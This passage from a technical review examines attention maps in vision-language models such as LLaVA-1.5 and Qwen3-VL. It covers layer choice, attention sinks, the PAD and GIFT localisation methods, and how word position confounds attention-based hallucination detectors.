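| Kang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Two top-ranked localisation heads | 14 |
| Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Best crops on a few TextVQA questions | 14 |
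| Liu, Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attention concentrated on the evidence | 16–26 |
| Song and Yoo | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Least overlap between prompts | 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Least overlap between prompts | 18–21 |

Differences in what was measured can at least partly explain why the first four rows disagree, while differences between models can't. Overlap between prompts shows how much attention changes, not whether it moves to the right place. A layer's attention could change greatly with every new question and still highlight irrelevant patches. But "What is the woman holding?" and "What is next to her ear?" have the same core region, so a layer that locates it perfectly would show high overlap between the two.

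The precise numbers in the table also deserve less weight than they seem to. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues chose layer 14 using a small set of examples, but cropping with the average of all layers gave slightly better accuracy on TextVQA (55.5% against 55.2%), so many layers contain usable information about location.

Song and Yoo's layer 24 is about three quarters of the way through the model, and elsewhere in the paper they class it as "final". That fits poorly with their conclusion about the middle layers. When they boosted attention at one layer at a time in the 13-billion-parameter version, the best layer ranged from 2 to 30, depending on the benchmark and the choice of tokens.

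Sinks make late layers look less responsive to the question than they are, and this affects some measures more than others. Zhang and colleagues looked for the layers in Qwen3-VL-8B that depend on the question by comparing the eight most-attended tokens under the real question with those under an unrelated prompt, for 150 images from five data sets. If four of the eight are sinks and the other four change completely, the two sets still share a third of their combined tokens, even though those other four may follow the question closely.

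This seems to happen in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. The raw map locates the target best in the middle layers and its success falls to zero once sinks dominate, but the key edit restores much of that success in the upper half of the layers. A few sinks at the top of the ranking therefore account for some of the map's apparent insensitivity to the question. Liu, Chen and colleagues use the AUC, which such sinks barely affect, so it makes sense that they find useful layers higher up. Before using the maps, they also replace any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average.

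However, sinks probably do not explain all of Song and Yoo's result. In LLaVA-1.5, an overlap of one half would require about 19 of the 29 top tokens to stay the same, and the model usually has fewer sinks than that. Some ordinary tokens must therefore also receive steady attention in the early and late layers, perhaps because they cover objects that stand out under any prompt.

Findings about the early layers can also differ because of how attention is measured. Bi and colleagues add up the attention on the whole image and report that it is high in the first layers, dips, rises again in the intermediate layers and declines towards the end. Liu, Chen and colleagues calculate attention per token and report that early layers focus overwhelmingly on text. Both could be correct. In a prompt with 576 image tokens and 74 text tokens, the image could receive 53% of all attention even if each of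 its tokens got only 60% of the average across all tokens.

Neither figure measures whether the attention reaches the right place. In LLaVA-1.5, the first layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the image. In the ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the most-attended token was inside the target box on at most 9% of images throughout the first quarter of the layers. The earliest layers in these studies are therefore of little use, at least for locating the target.

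All these studies rely on attention maps, but a layer whose map highlights the evidence may have little effect on the answer. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) more directly traces where the model combines visual and textual information into an answer, by blocking attention between chosen groups of image and text tokens at different layers.

In some newer models, how well a layer locates the target depends more on its type than its depth. Gemma-4 locates targets in its few full-attention layers, where every token can attend to all earlier ones, and not in its sliding-window layers. At the best layer, the most-attended token is in the target box on 66% of images in Gemma-4-12B, 53% in Gemma-4-E4B and 24% in Gemma-4-E2B. Zhang and colleagues therefore use only the full-attention layers in these models. Those layers are five or six apart, so a rule such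 as "use the layer halfway up" could easily pick one that doesn't locate the target.

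## Positive attention dynamics: the definition and the argument

Lyu and colleagues measure how much the attention on each image token rises from one layer to the next. They call the average of these rises positive attention dynamics, or PAD, and argue that it highlights the core region even when sinks dominate the ordinary attention map. Unlike the key edit, which cleans an attention map by changing the model's keys, PAD leaves the sinks in place.

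The claim is strongest as a comparison with static attention. Lyu and colleagues argue that PAD is more reliable when a model has sinks, but they expect it to weaken only "most attention sinks". PAD also needs little extra computation because it uses attention weights that the model computes anyway. It requires no second model, target boxes or list of sink dimensions. Reading a key-edited map without disturbing the answer takes an extra pass through the model. If PAD located core regions about as well as that map, it would be more convenient.

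### The formula

Let $A_l(j)$ be the attention that image token $j$ receives at layer $l$, averaged over all the heads in that layer, and let $L$ be the number of layers. PAD keeps each increase, replaces each decrease with zero and takes the average:

$$\Delta^+_l(j)=\max\big(0,\;A_l(j)-A_{l-1}(j)\big),\qquad P(j)=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}\Delta^+_l(j)$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so the average covers 31 steps. If a token's attention rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and then falls back to 0.02, the first step adds 0.03 to the sum and the second adds nothing. If decreases counted too, the values in between would cancel, and the sum would be the last layer's attention minus the first layer's.

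Lyu and colleagues base the argument on three patterns they observed in LLaVA-1.5. Attention on core regions rises markedly several times across the layers, though it sometimes falls. Attention on most of the background stays low and changes little. Attention on sinks can jump, but the jumps are irregular and don't follow the meaning of the question. They conclude that the summed increases should be largest in the core region.

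Even if all three observations are correct, the conclusion doesn't follow. The observations distinguish repeated rises from sporadic ones, but the formula adds up the sizes of the rises regardless of how many there are. One rise of 0.08 counts as much as two rises of 0.04, so a sink that makes a single large jump can outscore a core token that rises repeatedly.

### What PAD adds up

The following identity is not in Lyu and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their formula and shows when the argument works. For one image token, let $U$ be the sum of all its increases and $D$ the sum of the sizes of all its decreases. The difference $U-D$ is the overall change, $A_L-A_1$. The sum $U+D$ is the total variation $V$, which is the distance the attention travels up and down over all the layers. Adding the two equations gives $2U=V+A_L-A_1$, so

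$$P(j)=\frac{U}{L-1}=\frac{V(j)+A_L(j)-A_1(j)}{2(L-1)}$$

PAD is therefore high for tokens whose attention moves a lot or ends much higher than it began. These made-up tokens in a five-layer model show what that means in practice:

| Token | Attention at layers 1 to 5 | Average attention | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady sink | .30, .30, .30, .30, .30 | .300 | 0 |
| Sink that appears at layer 2 | .01, .30, .30, .30, .30 | .242 | .0725 |
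| Sink that appears and then vanishes | .01, .30, .30, .30, .01 | .184 | .0725 |
| Sink that fluctuates | .30, .20, .30, .20, .30 | .260 | .0500 |
| Core token | .01, .05, .02, .06, .03 | .034 | .0200 |
| Background token | .01, .01, .02, .01, .01 | .012 | .0025 |

For the core token, the total variation is .04 + .03 + .04 + .03 = .14 and the overall change is .02, so PAD is (.14 + .02) / 8 = .02.

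PAD completely removes the steady sink, which is the kind of sink the argument describes, even though it is the brightest token on the static map. The other three sinks still outrank the core token, but by less. For example, the sink that appears at layer 2 has 7.1 times the core token's average attention but only 3.6 times its PAD. The core token would be easier to see on a heat map, but it still wouldn't be the brightest spot.

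A sink can have a high PAD even if its attention changes little relative to its size. If its attention alternates between .28 and .32, it varies by only about 7% around .30, yet its PAD over five layers is .02, the same as for the core token, whose attention at least triples at each rise. PAD improves on the static map only if attention on core tokens varies more, relative to its size, than attention on sinks. If all tokens fluctuated by the same percentage, PAD would rank them in nearly the same order as static attention does.

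So the claim depends on an empirical question about how steady sinks are from layer to layer, and the answer may differ between models.

### Whether core regions rise repeatedly

There is good evidence that attention reaches the target object partway through a model. In all but one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the share of images whose most-attended token was in the target box first reached 20% between layers 9 and 17. The exception was Pixtral-12B, where a sink remains the most-attended token throughout. This pattern is consistent with a rise in attention on the target, though a ranking can also change because other tokens lose attention.

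There is less evidence that attention to a token rises repeatedly. Lyu and colleagues show heat maps from several layers of LLaVA-1.5, but they don't plot attention to individual tokens across layers or count how often it rises. Repeated rises would not be surprising, since only a few heads locate objects and they sit in particular layers. Attention to the object would rise whenever a layer with such a head follows a layer without one.

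Lyu and colleagues instead suggest that attention rises as the model refines its understanding. But each layer computes new attention weights with its own matrices rather than adjusting the previous layer's weights, and heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection. Only the hidden states carry over. A rise in attention to a token from layer 13 to layer 14 may mean that the model has identified the token as important, or only that layer 14 contains a head that locates objects.

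Heads in neighbouring layers don't correspond to one another, so PAD has to compare averages over heads, which dilutes the contribution of the few heads that attend to the relevant part of the image. A large rise in one head can be tiny in the average, while attention to a sink shrinks much less if many heads attend to it. Suppose one of 32 heads gives 40% of its attention to a token on the phone, and the others give it none. The token's average attention is then 1.25%. If half the heads give 40% of theirs to a sink, the sink's average is 20%.

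### Whether the background stays low

In the figures, most background tokens receive little attention in every layer. But Lyu and colleagues also report that attention becomes more diffuse in the later layers and spreads to less relevant regions, and PAD counts that spread as a rise. The rise per token is probably small. If ten percentage points of attention spread evenly over 500 background tokens, each would gain 0.02 points, much less than a clear rise on the phone.

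Small fluctuations are a bigger concern because PAD adds up their rises without subtracting their falls. If a background token's attention alternates between .001 and .002 across a 32-layer model, its 16 rises sum to .016, as much as a single climb from .001 to .017. PAD might therefore be noisier than an average of static maps, in which random ups and downs largely cancel. Measuring how much ordinary tokens fluctuate would show whether this matters, and smoothing the map over neighbouring tokens would reduce the noise.

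### Whether sinks rise

In LLaVA-1.5, many sinks form at layer 2 and last until the end. If attention on a sink rises at layer 2 and then holds steady, PAD counts only that one rise. Luo and colleagues' averages suggest a rise of about 1.1 percentage points, the gap between a language-model sink and an ordinary image token. A core token could plausibly match that with eleven rises of 0.1 percentage points each over the 31 steps. So LLaVA-1.5, the model in which Lyu and colleagues observed the three patterns, is a fairly favourable case for PAD.

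Qwen3-VL-8B is a harder case for positive attention dynamics (PAD). Its sinks appear about halfway through the model, and at the peak layer each takes roughly 17% of the attention on the image. Tokens on the target often receive 10 to 100 times the uniform share, or 0.3% to 3%. If the total attention on the image stayed the same, a target token would have to climb from zero to 3% nearly six times to match one sink's jump. Attention on the sinks collapses in the last layer, but this doesn't lower their PAD scores because PAD ignores decreases.

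In Gemma-4, attention on the sinks probably rises repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found sinks only in the sliding-window layers. Seven or eight full-attention layers are spread among these, and in them no image token takes a large share of the attention. Attention on the sinks should therefore drop at each full-attention layer and jump back at the next sliding-window layer. In Gemma-4-E2B, the strongest image token receives an average of 21% of the question's attention in the sliding-window layers, so each return could add close to 21 points to its PAD sum. The sinks would then show the repeated, pronounced rises that are supposed to mark core regions. Computing PAD over the full-attention layers alone might avoid the problem.

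Song and Yoo found that only the middle layers follow the prompt, so sinks might lose attention in those layers and regain it later. The recovery would add to their PAD. A sink with attention of .30, .30, .05, .05 and .30 across five layers would have a PAD of .0625, about three times that of the core token in the table.

Lyu and colleagues' account of LLaVA-1.5 also suggests that attention to some sinks rises in the late layers. They write that sinks increasingly dominate the map towards the final layer, and that the final layer gives more attention to the image as a whole. If both the image's total attention and the sinks' share of it increase, the sinks' attention weights must rise. The identity also shows that PAD includes $A_L$, the static attention in the last layer, which is a related problem because Lyu and colleagues consider this map the most distorted by sinks.

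The formula might fit the argument better with a small change, such as leaving out the steps at which sinks form, counting the rises instead of adding up their sizes, or capping each step's contribution. With a cap of .04 per step, the sink that appears at layer 2 would score .01 and the core token would still score .02, so the core token would rank higher. However, a cap would need a different value for each model, and it would not help against sinks that rise as often as core tokens do.

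### When the whole image gains attention

Attention to the whole image can also rise without shifting from one part of it to another. Suppose the image's share of all attention doubles from 10% to 20% between two layers, and every image token's weight doubles with it. A sink that goes from 6% to 12% gains 6 points, while a token on the phone that goes from 0.2% to 0.4% gains only 0.2 points. The sink therefore scores thirty times as high under PAD, even though the ranking within the image hasn't changed.

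If the attention to every image token grows by a factor $c$, token $j$ gains $(c-1)A_{l-1}(j)$, which is proportional to the attention it already had. PAD then adds a scaled copy of the static map, including the sinks.

Bi and colleagues found a general rise of this kind in the intermediate layers, and Lyu and colleagues report a shift from the system instruction to the image in the final layer. Softmax makes such rises hard to avoid, because any drop in attention to the text scales up the weights of all image tokens in a head together.

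One remedy is to divide each layer's map by the total attention on the image before taking differences, so that PAD measures changes in each token's share of that attention. This removes the doubling in the example but introduces a different artefact. When sinks that held 60% of the image's attention disappear, the shares of all other tokens grow by a factor of 2.5, so PAD gives the highest scores to the remaining tokens that already had the largest shares. That would at least favour ordinary tokens over the sinks.

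### The evidence from heat maps

The direct evidence that PAD locates core regions consists of pictures. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, Lyu and colleagues place static maps from evenly spaced layers and a static map averaged over all layers next to a PAD map. A few bright sinks dominate the static maps, while the PAD maps are brighter on the relevant objects. The paper adds several worked cases:

- In a picture of an apple, the model answers a question about its colour. Attention changes are most strongly concentrated on the apple when the model writes "apple" and "red".
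- In a photograph with a small phone and a partly hidden bag, the model wrongly answers that each is absent. Static attention on them is weak, but PAD highlights the area around the phone for one question and the hand and bag for the other.
- In a cluttered scene, the model overlooks several cups near a large bottle. PAD picks up attention on the cups in the middle layers that has faded by the last one.
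- In a long caption, the model writes that a dog is running towards the water when it is running away from it. PAD is concentrated around the dog.

The phone and the bag are the most informative case because both questions use the same photograph, so a map that only showed what stands out in the picture would not change. But the highlighted area for the bag includes the hand, and measuring how far the maps differ would require separate boxes for the two objects. The cups are also a useful case because the bottle is more prominent than they are. In the middle layers, however, attention reaches both the bottle and the cups, and the formula counts both.

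The dog example shows less about location. The model attended to the dog throughout the caption and still got the direction wrong, so the error didn't come from attending to the wrong place. The water is also part of the evidence for the direction, so a map centred on the dog covers only some of that evidence.

In all of these cases the object in question is in the picture, and the mistakes about the phone, the bag and the cups are wrong denials. These cases don't show what PAD highlights when a model is asked about an absent object, as in half of POPE's questions. Some image token will always have the highest PAD, even if nothing in the image is relevant to the question.

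Lyu and colleagues also point out that PADE, their method of strengthening attention with the PAD map, corrects the model's answers in several of these cases. This is at best indirect evidence about location, since Song and Yoo improved answers on TextVQA with maps that did not depend on the question.

The paper reports no score against labelled boxes. It appeared in February 2026 and was republished that July in the Findings of the ACL, a language-processing conference series, as *Revealing and Enhancing Core Visual Regions* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The new abstract repeats the claim about core regions and mentions no localisation score. Zhang and colleagues later scored several kinds of attention map on V\*'s boxes but did not include PAD.

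### GIFT: changes from word to word

Qi, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance*, had already proposed a method based on increases in attention. Their method, GIFT, stays at one layer and compares the attention from each word of the question with the attention from the word before:

$$\Delta A_{h,i,j}=\max\big(0,\;A_{h,i,j}-A_{h,i-1,j}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the head, $i$ the position in the question and $j$ the image token. GIFT averages these increases over the question's nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, which a standard language-processing program identifies. It uses only the half of the heads whose attention to the image increases most.

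| | PAD | GIFT |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | One layer with the layer before | One word with the word before |
| Layers | All | One, chosen for each model |
| Words | The word being generated | Content words in the question |
| Heads | All | The half with the largest increases |
| During a long answer | The map can change with every word | The map stays the same |
| Test against boxes | None reported | 1,000 images |

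GIFT compares attention between neighbouring words, which suits the definition of a sink better than comparing neighbouring layers. A sink attracts attention whatever the query, so its attention should be similar for both words and mostly cancel in the subtraction. The definition doesn't imply that a sink receives similar attention in neighbouring layers, and in several models it clearly doesn't. The cancellation in GIFT may still be incomplete, because a sink may get more attention from a word like "the" than from "apple". A general rise in attention on the image from one word to the next would also favour the sink, just as it does between layers.

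Qi and colleagues chose the layer with the largest summed increases, which is layer 11 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 18 in Qwen3-VL-8B. They repeated the choice with five random samples of 50 questions from each of two data sets, one about text in photographs and one about mathematics, and got the same layer every time. This stability doesn't prove that the layer locates objects well, but layer 18 is also the first layer in the range, 18 to 21, where Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's map depends most on the question. The two groups used different measures, and neither relied on boxes. At that depth the model's sinks are only beginning to appear, so GIFT largely avoids the jump that PAD would count.

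Qi and colleagues also measured how well GIFT's map localises objects. They took 1,000 MSCOCO images, each with a labelled object that was the only one of its kind, and asked LLaVA-style existence questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The score is the share of the map inside the object's box divided by the share of the image that the box covers, so a uniform map would score 1. The static map scored 5.40 and GIFT's map scored 11.92.

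This is evidence that increases in attention can help locate an object, though it probably overstates how much the subtraction contributes. The static map averages over every word of the question, including "Is there a", whose attention can't depend on the object's name because those words come before it. GIFT leaves out words such as "a" and "the" and selects its heads differently. A fairer baseline would be the static attention from the word "dog" alone, in the same heads. The average can also hide a lot of variation, since small boxes allow very high scores. For example, nine images with a score of 2 and one with a score of 100 would average 11.8.

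Lyu and colleagues object that GIFT may fail when a prompt names no object, as in "Please describe this image in detail." In two examples from Qi and colleagues, the map for a captioning prompt covers a tennis player, the ball and the court, and the map for a question about the weather highlights the sky and background. GIFT can therefore give sensible maps without a named object, but two examples don't show how often it does. A more basic limitation for captions is that GIFT computes its map once, before the answer begins, so the map can't shift from the player to the ball as the caption does. Lyu and colleagues instead draw a separate PAD map for each word.

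GIFT's result can't replace a test of PAD because, although both methods discard decreases, they subtract different things. A sink that cancels out in one subtraction can dominate the result of the other. Zhu and colleagues later compared GIFT with a version based on sink keys, but they scored the models' yes-or-no answers, not the maps.

### A test on the same boxes

Scoring PAD, static attention and key-edited maps on the same images, with the same target boxes, would settle most of this. V\* suits Qwen3-VL and InternVL because results for raw and key-edited maps already exist. LLaVA-1.5 should be tested on larger targets, such as those in RefCOCO, since a typical V\* target would cover only about two of its 576 image tokens. All three maps should come from the same text token, so that a difference between them can't be due to the choice of word. GIFT's map would be a useful addition.

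PAD would have a high standard to meet. In every full-attention model except Pixtral-12B, Zhang and colleagues found at least one middle layer where, with the key edit, the most-attended token lay in the target box on 68% to 84% of V\* images. They had chosen those layers without using the boxes. PAD doesn't require a choice of layer, so it could be useful even with a somewhat lower score. The AUC would also be worth reporting, because PAD could rank the target above nearly all of the background and still rank a sink first.

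The comparison should include a control for prominent objects. One could recompute each map with an unrelated question about the same image and check how much the score in the original box falls. If PAD scored as well with the unrelated question as with the original one, it would be detecting what stands out in the picture.

InternVL3-8B would help explain any success PAD has, because the model has almost no sink attention at its peak layer and PAD can't gain much there by suppressing sinks. If PAD still beat static attention in this model, the rises in attention would themselves carry information about the core region. If PAD did better only in models with sinks, its benefit would come from weakening them, and computing PAD after the key edit should then add little to the edited static map. The identity suggests that the token with the highest PAD in Qwen3-VL-8B will usually be a sink, unless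 the model's sinks are missing from the summed layers.

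## Whether attention distinguishes true from hallucinated content

Even a perfect map of the core region would help prevent errors only if models make them because their attention misses that region. Many researchers assume something close to this. The common view is that a model hallucinates when it gives the image too little attention and continues the text with whatever usually comes next, such as a bench in a street scene. If so, the model should attend less to the image when it hallucinates an object than when it names one that is in the picture.

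Early measurements seemed to confirm this. Much of the difference disappears, however, when one compares words at the same point in a caption.

### The evidence for too little attention

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 MSCOCO photographs and sorted the objects it named into 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated ones. For each word $y$, they computed the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR):

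$$\text{SVAR}(y)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i\in I}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{y,i}$$

Here $\alpha^{(l,h)}_{y,i}$ is the weight that image token $i$ receives in head $h$ of layer $l$ when the model predicts the word. SVAR averages the image's total attention over the heads and adds up the results for layers 5 to 18. Jiang and colleagues chose these layers because object words draw on the image there, while the logit lens can't decode sensible words from the image tokens until layers 19 to 26. They conclude that the model first collects visual information and then interprets it.

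Real words had a higher average SVAR in all four models they tested. Dividing by the number of layers gives the image's average share of attention per layer:

| Model | Layers | SVAR, real words | SVAR, hallucinated words | Image's share per layer, real and hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 12% and 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 11% and 8% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 2.25 | 1.67 | 19% and 14% |
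| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 5.86 | 5.43 | 53% and 49% |

With thousands of words per model, chance can't explain these gaps, but the two groups overlap a good deal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, SVAR separates them with an AUC of 74, where random guessing would give 50.

The middle layers are also probably not special. Jiang and colleagues trained a small classifier on each head's attention to the image. It reached an AUC of 90.2 with layers 5 to 18 and 89.6 with only the first five layers, where the model has hardly begun to process the image.

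*AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 10,000 photographs with 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated words. In layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens typically received 1 to 1.5 times as much attention when the next word was real as when it was hallucinated. The gap was wider for the earlier words of the caption, which each received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much attention when the next word was real. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these earlier words contain a useful summary of the image.

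The second result could be an artefact of averaging. Suppose the earlier words of a caption always receive 20% of the attention in total. If there are 20 of them, each gets 1% on average, and if there are 50, each gets 0.4%. A word with 20 words before it would then give each of them 2.5 times as much attention as a word with 50 before it, whether or not either word is correct. If real words tend to come earlier in captions, this alone could produce the reported gap.

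The image's share of attention can also fall as the caption gets longer, because each new word adds a token that receives some of the attention. Suppose that, before softmax divides by the total, the image accounts for 12 units out of 100. If later caption words add another 50 units, the image's share falls from 12% to 8%, even though no image token's score has changed. This drop is about the size of the gap in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

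### Equal attention in later layers

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs and found no systematic difference in attention to the image between real and hallucinated words in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In these layers, attention to the image rises when the model names an object, and it concentrates on particular regions whether or not the object is in the photograph.

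This finding doesn't directly contradict SVAR, because the layers are different. Wang and colleagues describe layers 3 to 19 as dominated by text, which fits the image's share of roughly 10% of attention in Jiang and colleagues' data. But by the later layers, hallucinated words draw on the image as much as real ones do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model hallucinates because it makes little use of the image.

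According to Wang and colleagues, the content of the attended patches differs between real and hallucinated objects. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention. When LLaVA wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, those tokens decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, the most attended tokens covered a blurry patch of ground, and none decoded to anything like a phone.

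They turned this into a test that flags an object word as hallucinated if none of the three most-attended image tokens decodes to a word with a similar meaning. On another 500 photographs, the test had an F1 of 79, compared with 68 for SVAR, so the content of a few image tokens predicted hallucination better than the total amount of attention.

The mismatch is less clear evidence about what the model used. The three most-attended tokens may include sinks, which can decode to a meaningless word or to an object elsewhere in the picture. The test also uses only each token's top word. A patch whose top word is "ground" and whose second is "phone" counts as a mismatch, although it could have contributed to the model's output of "phone".

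In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one behind the key edit, also report that attention maps look similar for correct and hallucinated words. They then multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the prediction. By this measure, earlier words in the caption had less influence on hallucinated words than on correct ones. In one example from Qwen2-VL-7B, the correct word "wallpaper" depended strongly on the words before it, while the wrong colour "blue" did not. But their score is an average over all earlier words, so it needs the same check for caption length as the result from Zhong and colleagues.

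### Visual confusion and contextual expectation

To find out why attention lands on a patch that doesn't match the word, Wang and colleagues covered the most-attended patches in the photograph and had the model write a new caption. Some hallucinated words disappeared. The covered areas were often blurred or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-looking shape the model had called a bowl. Wang and colleagues call these cases visual uncertainty.

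Other hallucinated words remained. A model that had hallucinated a microwave in a kitchen still mentioned it, and its attention moved to other parts of the picture. The newly attended patches decoded correctly to objects in the picture. Wang and colleagues attribute these cases to a contextual prior, an expectation based on which objects usually appear together. They suggest that the model has learned to attend somewhere in the image before it names an object, even if the rest of the text has largely determined the word.

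In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first type was about twice as common as the second. This ratio probably overstates visual confusion, because a new caption can drop a word for unrelated reasons. For example, a model may write "The kitchen has wooden cabinets" instead of "The kitchen has a microwave" because an earlier word changed. Covering randomly chosen patches would show how often this happens. If 20% of hallucinated words also disappeared after random covering, the share due to the attended patches would be closer to half than to two thirds.

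*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* describes another test, which keeps the original caption. The model receives its own caption with a blank grey image and predicts each hallucinated word again. If the prediction stays the same, the researchers classify the hallucination as language-based. The two tests can disagree about the same word. After "The kitchen has a stove, a sink and a", the text alone may be enough to produce "microwave". Yet covering an ambiguous box in the photograph could lead the model to write a different sentence without a microwave. In that case, both the context and the picture contributed to the hallucination.

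Plenty of evidence suggests that expectation can override a clear picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time on altered images, such as a chicken with three legs. The models answered correctly only 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version.

### Hallucinations come late and are rarely repeated

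Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come later than real ones. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two trends can create an overall gap in attention between real and hallucinated words, even if there is no gap at any given position in the caption.

One study captioned 5,000 MSCOCO photographs with LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured attention in layers 5 to 18, averaged over the 20 most-attended image patches. Across all words pooled together, words for real objects had more attention to the image than hallucinated words, as in earlier studies. Among words at the same position in the caption, the difference disappeared or reversed, and at most positions hallucinated words had more. This kind of reversal between pooled data and subgroups is called Simpson's paradox.

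It arises because the pooled average depends on where the words occur. For a word of type $y$ (real or hallucinated), with attention $A$ and position $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid y]=\sum_t p(t\mid y)\,\mathbb{E}[A\mid y,t]$$

The last term is the average attention at one position, and $p(t\mid y)$ is the share of words of that type that occur there. Real words can have lower attention than hallucinated ones at every position and still have a higher pooled average if a larger share of them come early, where attention is high for all words.

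Repetition also skews the comparison. Models attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again. Captions often repeat real objects but usually mention a hallucinated one only once. Among words at the same position, those for real objects therefore include more repeats, which lowers their average attention to the image. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the remaining difference largely vanished.

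A made-up set of 125 object words shows both effects. Each percentage is the average attention to the image:

| Group of words | Real: number | Real: attention | Hallucinated: number | Hallucinated: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, first mention | 64 | 13% | 5 | 13% |
| Early, repeat | 16 | 8% | 0 | – |
| Late, first mention | 10 | 7% | 20 | 7% |
| Late, repeat | 10 | 5% | 0 | – |
| **All early words** | 80 | 12% | 5 | 13% |
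| **All late words** | 20 | 6% | 20 | 7% |
| **All words** | 100 | 10.8% | 25 | 8.2% |

The first four rows show that attention depends only on whether a word is early or late in the caption and whether it is a first mention, not on whether the object exists. The bottom row alone seems to support the idea that models hallucinate when they attend too little to the image. The two rows above it suggest the opposite, since hallucinated words have more attention in both halves of the caption.

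Looking only at first mentions isn't enough to fix the problem. In this example, the 74 real first mentions average 12.2% and the 25 hallucinated ones average 8.2%, so the misleading gap grows. The comparison has to hold both position and repetition fixed.

Sinks may affect the measure that Zohrabi et al. used. Choi et al. and Luo et al. count about ten sinks per layer in LLaVA-1.5, so sinks could make up around half of the 20 most-attended patches. Zohrabi et al. suggest that sinks may help explain the high attention behind hallucinated words. Repeating the analysis without the sinks would show whether attention to the rest of the image differs between true and hallucinated words.

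The four comparisons in LLaVA-1.5-7B fit together better than their conclusions suggest:

| Study | Layers | What the measure covers | Position held fixed? | Attention for real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 5–18 | Whole image | No | Higher |
| Zhong and colleagues | 5–18 | Average image token | No | Equal or up to 1.5 times as high |
| Wang and colleagues | 20–27 | Whole image | No | About equal |
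| Zohrabi and colleagues | 5–18 | 20 most-attended patches | Yes | Equal or lower, and about equal among first mentions |

Wang and colleagues didn't hold a word's position in the caption fixed either, but this probably matters less in the layers they studied. Zohrabi and colleagues found that attention to the image drops quickly over a caption in the first ten layers but stays fairly steady in the last ten, so pooling words from different positions should do little harm there. In those last ten layers, attention to the image was sometimes higher for hallucinated words than for real ones.

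Attention may still be informative, because averaging over heads may hide useful differences, just as it can hide the few heads that locate an object. Zohrabi and colleagues trained a detector that uses attention in each separate head along with position, repetition and the model's confidence. They balanced the training data so that position and repetition alone could not reveal whether an object was hallucinated. When they used the detector to filter LLaVA-1.5's captions, an average of 19.4% of captions still contained a hallucinated object. This rose to 22.0% without the per-head attention, and to 36.1% without position and repetition, which can be read from the caption alone.

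### Word position as a detector

If position accounts for much of the difference in attention, position alone should detect hallucinations nearly as well as attention does. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* compares SVAR with a baseline that scores each object by how many tokens into the caption it first appears. The baseline treats later objects as more likely to be hallucinated and ignores the picture and the caption's meaning. The comparison uses 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and only the first mention of each object.

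| Model | AUC, word position | AUC, SVAR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 79.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Average | 79.7 | 81.3 |

In the two LLaVA models, where most of this research began, a word's position in the text predicts hallucination slightly better than SVAR does. In the last three models, SVAR leads by four to five points. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because the researchers chose SVAR's layers separately for each of these models using 500 other photographs, while position has no settings to adjust. But tuning can't easily explain all of it. On Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR also leads clearly on the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure that gives more weight to how many flagged words are really hallucinations. It scores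 50.5, compared with 37.2 for position and 20.8 for random guessing.

Two detectors can have similar scores for different reasons, so the researchers also changed the position of words directly. For objects named in the fifth sentence of a caption or later, they deleted all the earlier sentences. This moves the word towards the start, but it also removes what those sentences said. In a second version, they replaced the earlier sentences with generic text of roughly the same length that didn't describe the image. The difference between the two versions estimates the effect of position alone.

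In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the drop in SVAR's hallucination score. Replacing the sentences lowered the score only about 7% as much as deleting them did. For PAS, a related detector that adds up the attention to earlier words of the caption, position accounted for 98% of the drop.

PAS also helps explain the result from Zhong and colleagues. PAS treats more attention to the earlier caption as a sign of hallucination, while Zhong and colleagues found less attention to each earlier word. Both can be true of a word late in the caption, because it has more earlier words to attend to, so their total share of attention is larger but each one gets less.

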